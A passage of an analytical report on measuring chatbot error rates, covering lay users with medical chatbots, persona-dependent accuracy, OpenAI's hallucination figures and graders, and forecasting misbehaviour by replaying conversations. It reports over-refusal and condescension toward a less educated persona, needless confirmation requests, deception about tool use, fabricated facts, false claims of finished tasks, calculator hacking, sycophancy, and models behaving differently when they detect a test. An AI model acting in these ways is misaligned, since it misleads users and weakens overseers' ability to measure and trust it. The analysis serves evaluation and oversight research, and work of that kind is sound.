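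Chang and colleagues also found that people using GPT-4o did better in mathematics than people working alone, though still worse than GPT-4o by itself. This may differ from the Oxford result because most details in a maths problem matter, whereas the doctors deliberately added irrelevant information to their scenarios so that participants had to work out what to mention. Even so, a model's own score was a poor guide to how well people did when using it. GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but its users scored only five to nine points higher than Llama's users.

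Simulation remains common before release. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, used simulated patients to validate a symptom assistant from the health company Verily. They reasonably present this as a step before clinical use, but simulation can't show how often real patients will misunderstand the assistant or leave something out.

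### Would newer models change the result?

All three models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but leave open whether the people using them will do better too.

Newer results for the models alone are mixed. According to ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?*, the hallucination rate on medical questions fell from 15.8% for GPT-4o to 1.6% for GPT-5 with extended thinking. But University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test in which the consumer health tool OpenAI launched in January 2026 underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Both results could be right, since a reply can make no false statement about a disease and still send the patient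 to the wrong place. The 960 replies in the second test came from only 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, so the 52% is less certain than it would be if every reply came from a separate case.

Neither result includes a layperson's decision. The Oxford figures roughly indicate what better answers alone could achieve. A relevant condition came up in 68.6% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants named one, about half as many. If a newer model named a relevant condition in every conversation and people took up its suggestions at the same rate, about half of participants would still fail to name one. A newer model might well raise that rate by asking more questions and offering fewer wrong alternatives, but only an experiment with people can show whether it does.

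Users may not notice an improvement. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm between the answers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave to patients' questions. Ten laypeople rated all three favorably, with little difference between them. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that user ratings are a poor substitute for checking decisions.

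A larger experiment could test the Oxford result. *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a trial registration from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes comparing an AI chatbot with a search engine for self-diagnosis among 6,360 participants. The trial ended in July 2025. Its design also records each participant's unaided first guess, so it can measure how often people abandon a correct answer after using the chatbot.

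### The same question from a different person

So far, users have differed in what they told the chatbot about their problem. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by putting a short biography of an imaginary user in front of each question. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. One set of tests used 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, with these results:

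| Biography before the question | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| American, more educated | 4.6% | 5.9% | 32.6% |
| Iranian, more educated | 4.0% | 5.2% | 23.0% |
| American, less educated | 3.8% | 8.3% | 25.7% |
| Iranian, less educated | 4.6% | 30.7% | 34.0% |

The percentages are the share of questions the model did not answer correctly, including refusals. For Claude, the share was seven times as high with the less educated Iranian's biography as with no biography. Some of the difference came from refusals. Across both of the study's question sets, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It refused to tell one user on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, saying the question had nothing to do with fishing, folk music or village life.

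Of the other two models, GPT-4 showed no significant differences between these biographies. Llama did badly with all of them, including the educated American's, so the extra text itself may have lowered its accuracy. The size of the effect also depends on how the biography is written. With another pair of biographies of less educated Iranians, Claude failed to answer about 20% of the questions correctly instead of 31%.

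To test the effect of English proficiency, the researchers used a second set of questions, about common misconceptions. All three models were significantly less accurate when the biography was by a non-native speaker. But these biographies were close to caricature ("I speak English but not fancy, yes?"), and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that the experiment is still relevant because chatbots increasingly remember personal details from earlier conversations. The models are also from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current products. Still, the Spanish-language gap in the 2026 voting answers shows that differences between groups of users persist.

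Even the largest of these gaps would barely change the overall error rate if the affected group sent few of the queries. Suppose a chatbot fails on 30.7% of one group's queries and 4.4% of everyone else's, and the group sends 2% of all queries. The overall rate is 0.98 × 4.4% + 0.02 × 30.7%, or 4.9%, which is only half a percentage point above the majority's rate.

The average error rate can even improve while the group's answers get worse. If an update cut the majority's error rate to 3.5% but raised the group's to 40%, the overall rate would fall from 4.9% to 4.2%, and the developer could truthfully announce fewer errors. A random check of 1,000 answers would include only about 20 given to the group, too few to measure its rate. As with rare types of question, the developer would have to sample the group separately, but would also have to know or guess who the users are.

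## ChatGPT measured on its own users' conversations

OpenAI has its users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it doesn't have to guess what people ask, as outside testers do. In August 2025 it published error rates for ChatGPT's models on prompts it described as representative of real use. It has since reported more results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The August figures are probably as close as the public has come to a user-weighted error rate for a major chatbot. But the test has changed since then, and the published error rates for GPT-5 Thinking alone range from 1.1% to 40%.

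### What OpenAI counted in August 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the procedure. The models answered the prompts with web browsing switched on, which is the default in ChatGPT. A grader, another language model with web access, then extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. The results appear in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

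| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Answers with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

The model gpt-5-thinking, which works through a problem before answering, replaced o3. The faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o.

The first row is the share of claims that were wrong, including minor errors. The second row leaves out minor errors, so it is lower than the share of answers that contain any error. OpenAI didn't publish that share, but its range can be calculated from the chart. An average gpt-5-thinking answer made 7.2 correct claims, and 4.5% of all claims were wrong, so each answer made about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 were wrong. If every wrong claim was in a different answer, 34% of answers contained an error, and if some answers had several,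 fewer did. The share of answers with any error was therefore between the second row's 4.8% and at most 34%.

The 4.8% was also the rate for gpt-5-thinking alone, not for ChatGPT as a whole. In GPT-5, gpt-5-main answered most questions and a router sent the harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. If gpt-5-main had answered 80% of queries, the share of answers with a major error would have been about 0.8 × 11.6% + 0.2 × 4.8%, or 10.2%. This estimate is rough because the router gave the two models different kinds of questions, and it leaves out the smaller "mini" models that took over when users reached their usage limits.

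The card's section on hallucinations doesn't state how many prompts OpenAI used or how it chose them, so outsiders can't check whether they were "representative". OpenAI did compare fixed prompts with live traffic for another fault, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On the fixed prompts, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The two sets of results agree well, and the same comparison would be useful for factual errors.

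### Why the same model was wrong on 40% of SimpleQA

The same card reports that gpt-5-thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA. Three things differ between this figure and the 4.5%:

- **The questions.** SimpleQA's writers kept only questions that had made some model fail, while ordinary conversations include plenty of easy ones.
- **The tools.** The models answered SimpleQA without web access.
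- **The unit.** The 40% is a share of answers, while the 4.5% is a share of claims.

Both figures are shares of answers, so the unit can't be the main reason for the gap. The effect of web access is harder to judge from this card, but OpenAI later measured it for GPT-5.2 Thinking. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), 6.1% of that model's answers to ChatGPT queries had errors with search and 12.0% without it. If search also halved the rate for gpt-5-thinking, its rate without search would have been roughly 10%, only a quarter of the SimpleQA figure. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the choice of questions.

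The choice of questions also determines how much better a new model looks. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking made 13% fewer errors than o3 (40% against 46%). On the ChatGPT prompts, its claim-level error rate was 65% lower. On a third group of prompts, which asked for biographies and other detailed answers, it made over 80% fewer errors. The grader in this third test was o3, so it was checking its own answers as well as its successor's.

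Models can even rank differently on SimpleQA than on the ChatGPT prompts. On SimpleQA, o3 was wrong on 46% of questions and gpt-5-main on 47%. On the ChatGPT prompts, o3's answers contained a major error nearly twice as often as gpt-5-main's.

### How far to trust the grader

To check the grader, OpenAI asked people to judge claims that the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on about 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed, which it took as a reason to trust the grader.

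The 75% agreement rate and the 4.5% error rate can hardly describe the same sort of claims. If the grader and a person each mark every claim as true or false, they can disagree only about claims that at least one of them marks false. The grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims false, so for the two to disagree about 25% of a random sample of those claims, the person would have to mark at least 20.5% false. But OpenAI found that people tended to catch fewer errors than the grader. The sample used to check the grader presumably contained many more doubtful claims than ordinary ChatGPT answers do. If so, the 75% doesn't show how often the grader is wrong about ordinary claims, which a reader would need to know to judge the 4.5% figure.

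Without it, the true error rate could be well above or below the measured one. If the grader misses a share m of the real errors and wrongly flags a share f of the true claims, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

Here is what a few assumptions would do to the August figures:

| Errors missed (m) | True claims flagged (f) | True rate for gpt-5-thinking | True rate for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
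| 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 0% | 9.0% | 25.4% |
| 20% | 2% | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.7% | 11.4% |

All four rows fit the published results equally well. gpt-5-thinking has a lower true error rate than o3 in every row, so the ranking seems reliable as long as the grader is equally accurate on both models. The size of the gap seems unreliable, since o3's rate ranges from less than three times gpt-5-thinking's to about seventeen times. Between the last two rows, two extra false alarms per hundred true claims reduce gpt-5-thinking's true error rate by almost 80% but o3's by only about a sixth.

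A very low measured error rate does limit false alarms. A grader that reports errors in 0.8% of claims can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.8% of the true ones. But all of the reported errors could still be false alarms, and the rate doesn't limit how many errors the grader misses. If the chatbot and the grader both search the web, they may well find the same mistaken page, and the grader will then mark the false claim as correct.

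### GPT-5's second set of figures

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and described almost the same test. It again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, a grader with web access, and the same two measures. But the results for GPT-5 Thinking, as reported by the news site Aigazine, were very different from those in August:

| | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
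|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The December figures are second-hand, but one matches OpenAI's launch post, which reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers with search were "without errors". The remaining 8.8% is the share that Aigazine gives for answers with a major error, so "without errors" seems to mean without major errors.

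For GPT-5 Thinking, the share of wrong claims fell by three quarters between the two cards, while the share of answers with a major error rose by half. A better model would normally improve on both measures, so the test must have changed. The fall in wrong claims is too large to fit OpenAI's only explanation, a general note that figures for older models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly" from those published at launch.

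These figures have two possible explanations. The first is that the new test ignored most minor errors. If answers still contained 7.5 claims on average, an error rate of 1.1% would mean 0.083 wrong claims per answer. For 7.3% of answers to contain a major error, nearly every wrong claim would have to be a major error, and almost no answer could have two wrong claims.

The second explanation is that the answers contained many more claims, because they were longer or because the grader split them into smaller claims. In August there were about seven wrong claims for every answer with a major error. If that ratio had stayed the same, the December answers would have contained about 47 claims each. Both explanations may be partly true, and OpenAI may also have used different prompts. The drop from 4.5% in August to 0.8% in December is largely due to a change in the test. The fair comparison is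 within the December card, where the claim-level rate fell from 1.1% to 0.8%.

Other press reports gave a third set of numbers. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing Mashable, lists hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These are evidently the shares of answers with errors when the models could not browse, because the launch post reports that 87.3% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers without search had no errors, which leaves 12.7%. A reader could therefore see the "hallucination rate" of GPT-5.2 Thinking given as 0.8%, 5.8% or 10.9%, depending on the article. The launch post, published on the same day as the card, implies a rate of 12.0% without search, possibly because its figures come from runs at maximum reasoning effort.

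OpenAI also reported that, with browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. This is presumably the share of individual claims that were wrong, because the share of answers with a major error was several times higher overall. A lawyer could easily misread it to mean that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong. At 0.8% per claim, an answer with 30 claims could still have a 21% chance of containing an error.

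The December card also reports a deception rate from real use. Before the release, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking to some users and had monitoring software read the model's written reasoning. By this measure, the model was deceptive in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Deception included making up facts or citations and sounding more confident than the reasoning justified. It didn't include honest mistakes, so a model can have a deception rate of 1.6% and still make major errors in 5.8% of its answers.

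### Conversations that users had flagged

In 2026 OpenAI began reporting results on conversations that users had flagged as containing a factual error. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalog of public claims, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on these conversations, and 52.5% fewer on "high-stakes" prompts about medicine, law and finance. Both figures are relative reductions, so the error rates themselves remain unknown. A 37.3% reduction could be a fall from 60% to 38% or from 6% to 3.8%.

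OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains the test more fully. The models answer de-identified conversations in which users of earlier models had reported an error. The grader then records whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, and that the rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production". This was the only test in the card's section on hallucinations, so the card does not update the previous year's figures of 4.8% and 5.8%.

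The warning is right because users selected this set adversarially, and they can report only the errors they notice. Someone who asks because they don't know the answer probably won't spot a wrong date that someone familiar with the subject would catch. The set therefore underrepresents convincing errors, which are arguably the most harmful kind. Users will also sometimes report a true statement they believe is false.

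The selection can also exaggerate a new model's advantage. Suppose each of two chatbots is wrong on its own fixed 10% of queries, and the two sets of queries are unrelated. If the developer builds a test from the first chatbot's errors, the first will fail every question and the second only 10% of them, although they are equally accurate overall. How much this favored Astra over Sol depends on whose answers the users had flagged, which the card describes only as coming from "prior models". The same problem affects the second measure even more directly, because a model is more likely to repeat its own old mistake than another model's.

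The test is still useful to a developer because a person has already pointed to a likely error in each conversation, so staff can see whether known problems have gone away. In a sample of ordinary conversations, a good model makes few errors, and graders spend most of their effort on answers with nothing wrong. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using difficult prompts in its safety tests, saying that newer models had come close to perfect scores on the older, easier set. It calls the difficult prompts "Production Benchmarks", although their error rates don't represent average use either.

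A developer could in principle convert a rate on hard prompts into one for normal use. OpenAI did this in the GPT-5.2 card for a test of whether answers differ in harmful ways between users with typically male and female names. It had chosen prompts that were ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divided the result by ten. The converted rate is accurate only if the factor is, and the factor has to be measured on normal traffic and may change with each model. OpenAI has published no factor for the flagged conversations.

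Since the Astra card first appeared, OpenAI has added results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which also made fewer errors on flagged conversations than their predecessors. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The Astra card says that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because the prompts and graders change, and the same caution applies to comparing models across these cards.

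### The 4.2% in the Astra launch post

The press picked up a different number. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table row labeled "Internal hallucination benchmark", with 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post doesn't explain the row, but the figures probably measure false claims that the models make about themselves. The row is in the table on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), and the text above describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. That is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2, which is 2.9. A chatbot that promises to send a reminder when it has no way of doing so would fail a test like this, even if it answered history questions correctly.

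The 4.2% probably does not come from the user-flagged conversations. OpenAI expected very high error rates on those, and 4.2% would be remarkably low for questions that earlier models had got wrong. If the figure concerns the model's own abilities, it does not measure how often Astra gets facts about the world wrong.

The figure also changed twice within about a day. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post. The first copies, from the afternoon of September 3, showed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. By 5:20 p.m., after OpenAI had withdrawn and restored the post, it showed 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, it showed the original figures again.

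OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, because settings often change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score.

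Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and that better numbers help its marketing. They also complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

The missing number of items matters for judging OpenAI's defense. A drop from 4.2% to 2% would mean going from 21 errors to 10 on 500 items, which chance could just about produce, but from 210 to 100 on 5,000 items, which chance could not explain. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, which suggests that OpenAI had changed something about the test or its settings. The revision also increased Astra's apparent advantage from 2.9 times to 4.7 times. That could support the charge of marketing, but OpenAI reversed the change, and some of its other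 revisions that week raised the scores of models from its rival Anthropic.

With "noise within a few percentage points", the true value of an error rate measured at 4.2% could be twice as high or close to zero. The same noise hardly matters for a test on which models score 60% or 70%.

### Two estimates from outside OpenAI

AuthenHallu, a dataset of real conversations between people and 25 language models, contains hallucinations in 31.4% of its 800 query-response pairs. OpenAI's figure for gpt-5-thinking is far lower, at 4.8%, but it counts only major errors and covers one model with browsing. GPT-4o, tested on the same prompts as gpt-5-thinking, made a major error in 20.6% of its answers, so a rate of around 30% for any kind of hallucination across a mixture of models isn't surprising.

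If the pairs were independent, sampling error would be about three percentage points either way. But the 31.4% is an average over 25 models, so it may not match the rate for the model a given person uses. If the 800 pairs were spread evenly, each model would have 32, and a rate of 31.4% on 32 answers has a margin of error of 16 points. The dataset is large enough to estimate a rate for the whole collection, but too small to rank the models in it.

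The other estimate is for a single product, a Korean finance service in live use, and puts its hallucination rate at 21.9%. This figure is an extrapolation from an inspection of flagged answers. In general, an estimate of this kind has two parts:

error rate = F × C + (1 − F) × U.

F is the share of all answers that are flagged, C is the share of inspected flags that mark real errors, and U is the error rate among unflagged answers. F comes from the service's records and C from the inspection. Neither source provides U, so the estimate requires an assumed value. The simplest assumption is that unflagged answers contain no errors.

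Suppose that 30% of answers had a flag and that 73% of the inspected flags were real errors. (These values are invented, but they give the right product.) The first part of the formula is then 0.30 × 73%, or 21.9%, which is the whole error rate if U is zero. If 5% of the unflagged answers are wrong, the rate rises to 25.4%, and if 10% are wrong, it rises to 28.9%. An estimate that sets U to zero is therefore a lower limit, as long as the inspectors judged the flags correctly and looked at a fair sample of them.

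Checking a random sample of unflagged answers would help fix this. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, the rule of three would put U below about 1%, and the unflagged answers would add at most 0.7 points to the total. OpenAI could do something similar to estimate the error rate in ordinary use, instead of only testing on known failures from flagged conversations. It knows how many answers users report and could check a random sample of the rest.

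## Predicting the rate before release by replaying conversations

A developer would like to know a model's user-weighted error rate before deciding whether to release it, but an unreleased model has no traffic to sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI gives a new model the conversations that people had with the old one and grades the new model's next response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also checked the resulting forecasts against real traffic after release, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have done for its factual error rates.

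### How the replay works

The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
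4. An AI grader with fixed instructions checks the replies for each listed behavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

Suppose someone asked the old model for a cake recipe and then asked how to replace the eggs. The new model receives the request, the old model's recipe and the question about eggs, and writes only the answer to that question. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

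The forecast is R(D) = Σ D(q) × p(q), with D from the old model's users and p from the new model. The true rate after release has the same form, but with D from the new model's users. The forecast is therefore accurate if people keep asking much the same things and the new model behaves the same way in the replay as in the product.

### Twenty kinds of misbehavior

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 undesired behaviors and did not forecast factual errors in general. Eleven of the behaviors concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine include deceiving users about tool use, claiming to have finished a task and asking for needless confirmation.

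The category closest to factual error is "fabricated facts", in which the model presents something as true although its written reasoning indicates that it isn't. A wrong date doesn't count if the model's reasoning also treats it as correct. GPT-5.2 Thinking fabricated facts in 0.27% of its replies in use, while OpenAI reported major factual errors in 5.8% of the same model's answers. The two tests sampled different conversations, but even if every fabrication was also a major error, fabrications would make up less than a twentieth of the answers with major errors.

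### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strictest test. The researchers had improved the simulation, so they revised these forecasts after the model's release, but they fixed them before looking at the real rates. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

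Across 60 combinations of behavior and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that agreement arises because some behaviors are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlations calculated from the published rates are 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates reused as forecasts.

Predicting the direction of change is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", an adversarially selected set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Among the comparable categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change for 92%, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

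These percentages represent 12 and 7 cases out of 13. The methods differed in only five cases, and the replay was right in all of them. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where none of the models had failed on any of the hard prompts, so the prompts could not indicate a change in either direction. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven, which is weaker evidence for the replay than the percentages suggest.

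The replay had no overall advantage over assuming that each behavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The researchers compared the two forecasts using a score they had chosen in advance, which measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The replay scored better on 11 of 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). It had been slightly ahead until the researchers corrected GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had miscopied as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268.

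A simpler measure is the ratio between forecast and actual rates. By that measure, the replay was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold and on 3 of the 9 that changed less. It seems most useful for behaviors that change more, but a developer doesn't know before release which ones those will be.

Some of the GPT-5.4 results show how much the quality of the forecasts varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

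| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was excellent, because it predicted a threefold rise that a forecast based on the old rate would have missed. The forecast for fabricated facts got the direction wrong. It predicted that the rate would halve, but the rate rose by a fifth.

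The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as predicted. The problem had become three times as common, but anyone relying on the forecast would have thought it was nearly solved.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. If forecasts of factual errors were about as accurate, a predicted rate of 4% would mean an actual rate between 2.7% and 6% about half the time, and a rate outside that range otherwise. This is accurate enough to notice that a rate has tripled, but not to support an advertised figure such as "4.2%".

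### Changed conversations or an unrealistic test?

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed or because the replay doesn't match the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after release. For each behavior, this gives three rates:

- A, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations
- B, the replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations
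- C, the rate in GPT-5.4's real replies

The total error is A/C = (A/B) × (B/C). A and B use the same model and test environment, so A/B shows the effect of the changed conversations. B and C use the same model and traffic, so B/C shows the effect of the environment. The two effects can partly cancel, with one ratio above 1 and the other below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have distorted the rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold (20.7/2.5 ≈ 8.3). The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

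Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay. A web page may have changed or a file may be gone, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding tasks, OpenAI therefore uses a second model to imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time. Without these sources, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

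The bank Nubank also tests customer-service agents in simulation before release, substituting an imitation for any tool that could change an account. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this simulation as an aid to developers rather than a reproduction of real use. Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated conversations, which are enough to reveal a broken tool but far too few to estimate a low error rate.

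A replay would also be misleading if the model recognized it as a test and behaved differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of conventional test items. The match was worse for GPT-6 Astra. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic (OpenAI's system card), though the comparison is not exact because other models produced the original traffic.

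Being tested also does not always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model what the test was for made a significant difference, but telling it that it was being tested did not.

OpenAI already publishes forecasts of this kind, but they have been hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) predicted that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would be flagged for harassment, not counting the product's other safeguards. In the next card, for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation so much.

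The newer card instead compares the rates from replaying the same conversations with each model. If the artificial environment doubles the rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. However, users can't tell from the ratio alone how often the behavior will occur.

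### How rare a behavior the sample can reveal

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. They assumed that their audit of real conversations would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one below 5%, the risk for each had to be at most 0.5%.

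The threshold θ is therefore the rate at which a behavior has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in N conversations. That happens when its expected number of appearances, Nθ, is about 20. With N = 700,000,

θ ≈ 20/700,000 = 0.00286%.

The rule of three would give a limit of only 0.0004%, but that limit applies to a single known behavior that a grader can recognize from one example. An audit for unknown behaviors needs more examples.

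The number of conversations needed to find a behavior is inversely proportional to its rate. About 20,000 conversations are enough to find a new behavior that occurs in 0.1% of replies, but finding one that occurs once in a million replies would take 20 million. A behavior just below the study's threshold would still occur about 28,000 times a day in a product that gives a billion replies daily.

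The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. That supports the prediction only if the audit notices everything that appears ten times. The only evidence that it does is the researchers' finding that their audit of a simulated release would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this doesn't show that the audit would find something that appears only about ten times.

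### Missing users and changing users

The sample leaves out a large part of OpenAI's business:

- companies on ChatGPT Enterprise
- developers who use the models through the API or the coding tool Codex
- people who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments and OpenAI's own employees

The check after release can't reveal any problem this causes, because it leaves out the same groups. Suppose the sampled users account for 70% of all replies and see errors in 5% of them, while everyone else sees errors in 15%. The overall rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15%, or 8%. A forecast of 5% would exactly match the rate among sampled users but be well below the overall rate. The excluded users could instead see fewer errors than the sampled users. Either way, people who upload contracts or use a model inside medical software probably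 ask different questions from the average ChatGPT user.

Users also adapt to new models. If a new model is better at research, people will bring it harder research questions, and conversations from before its release can't include many of them. One extra false-premise question per hundred queries raised the imaginary chatbot's error rate from 3.3% to 3.9%, but a replay of the old conversations would still have predicted 3.3%.

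In the GPT-5.4 study, changes in the conversations caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold, but this was a fairly easy test. The models were similar, and the real conversations came from the second and third weeks after release, when many users may not yet have discovered what the new model could do. Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to a model with substantially new abilities.

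Conversations change even under the same model. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. Still, it suggests replaying the most recent conversations instead of a sample from several months, as the researchers did.

### Forecasting factual errors

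OpenAI writes that the method could forecast any property of a model in use, and for factual errors the sample could be much smaller. If 5.8% of answers contain a major error, a random sample of 2,000 answers would give a margin of sampling error of about one percentage point.

Honest mistakes would be harder to grade than fabricated facts. A grader can spot a fabricated fact, as OpenAI defines it, by looking for a contradiction between the model's reasoning and its answer, but it has to find out what is true to spot an honest mistake. OpenAI has had trouble even with fabricated facts. It suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false flags in its GPT-5.5 results, and the GPT-5.6 card describes the grader for this category as less precise. A fact-checker would have similar trouble with claims about a person whose name had been removed.

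Checking the forecast after release doesn't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader is used for both the forecast and the later measurement. If it misses half of all factual errors, both figures will be half the true rate, so they will match. A match would show that the conversations and the test environment were realistic, but people would still have to check a sample of the grader's verdicts.

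Replaying old questions also creates false errors. A user who asked in March who was leading a league should get the March standings, but a model that searches the web in April will find the April ones. The tester would have to give the model the March search results or grade its answer against the April standings.

OpenAI has apparently not published a pre-release forecast of factual error rates based on replayed conversations, although its system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra use replayed conversations to estimate misbehavior.

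### Public conversations as a substitute

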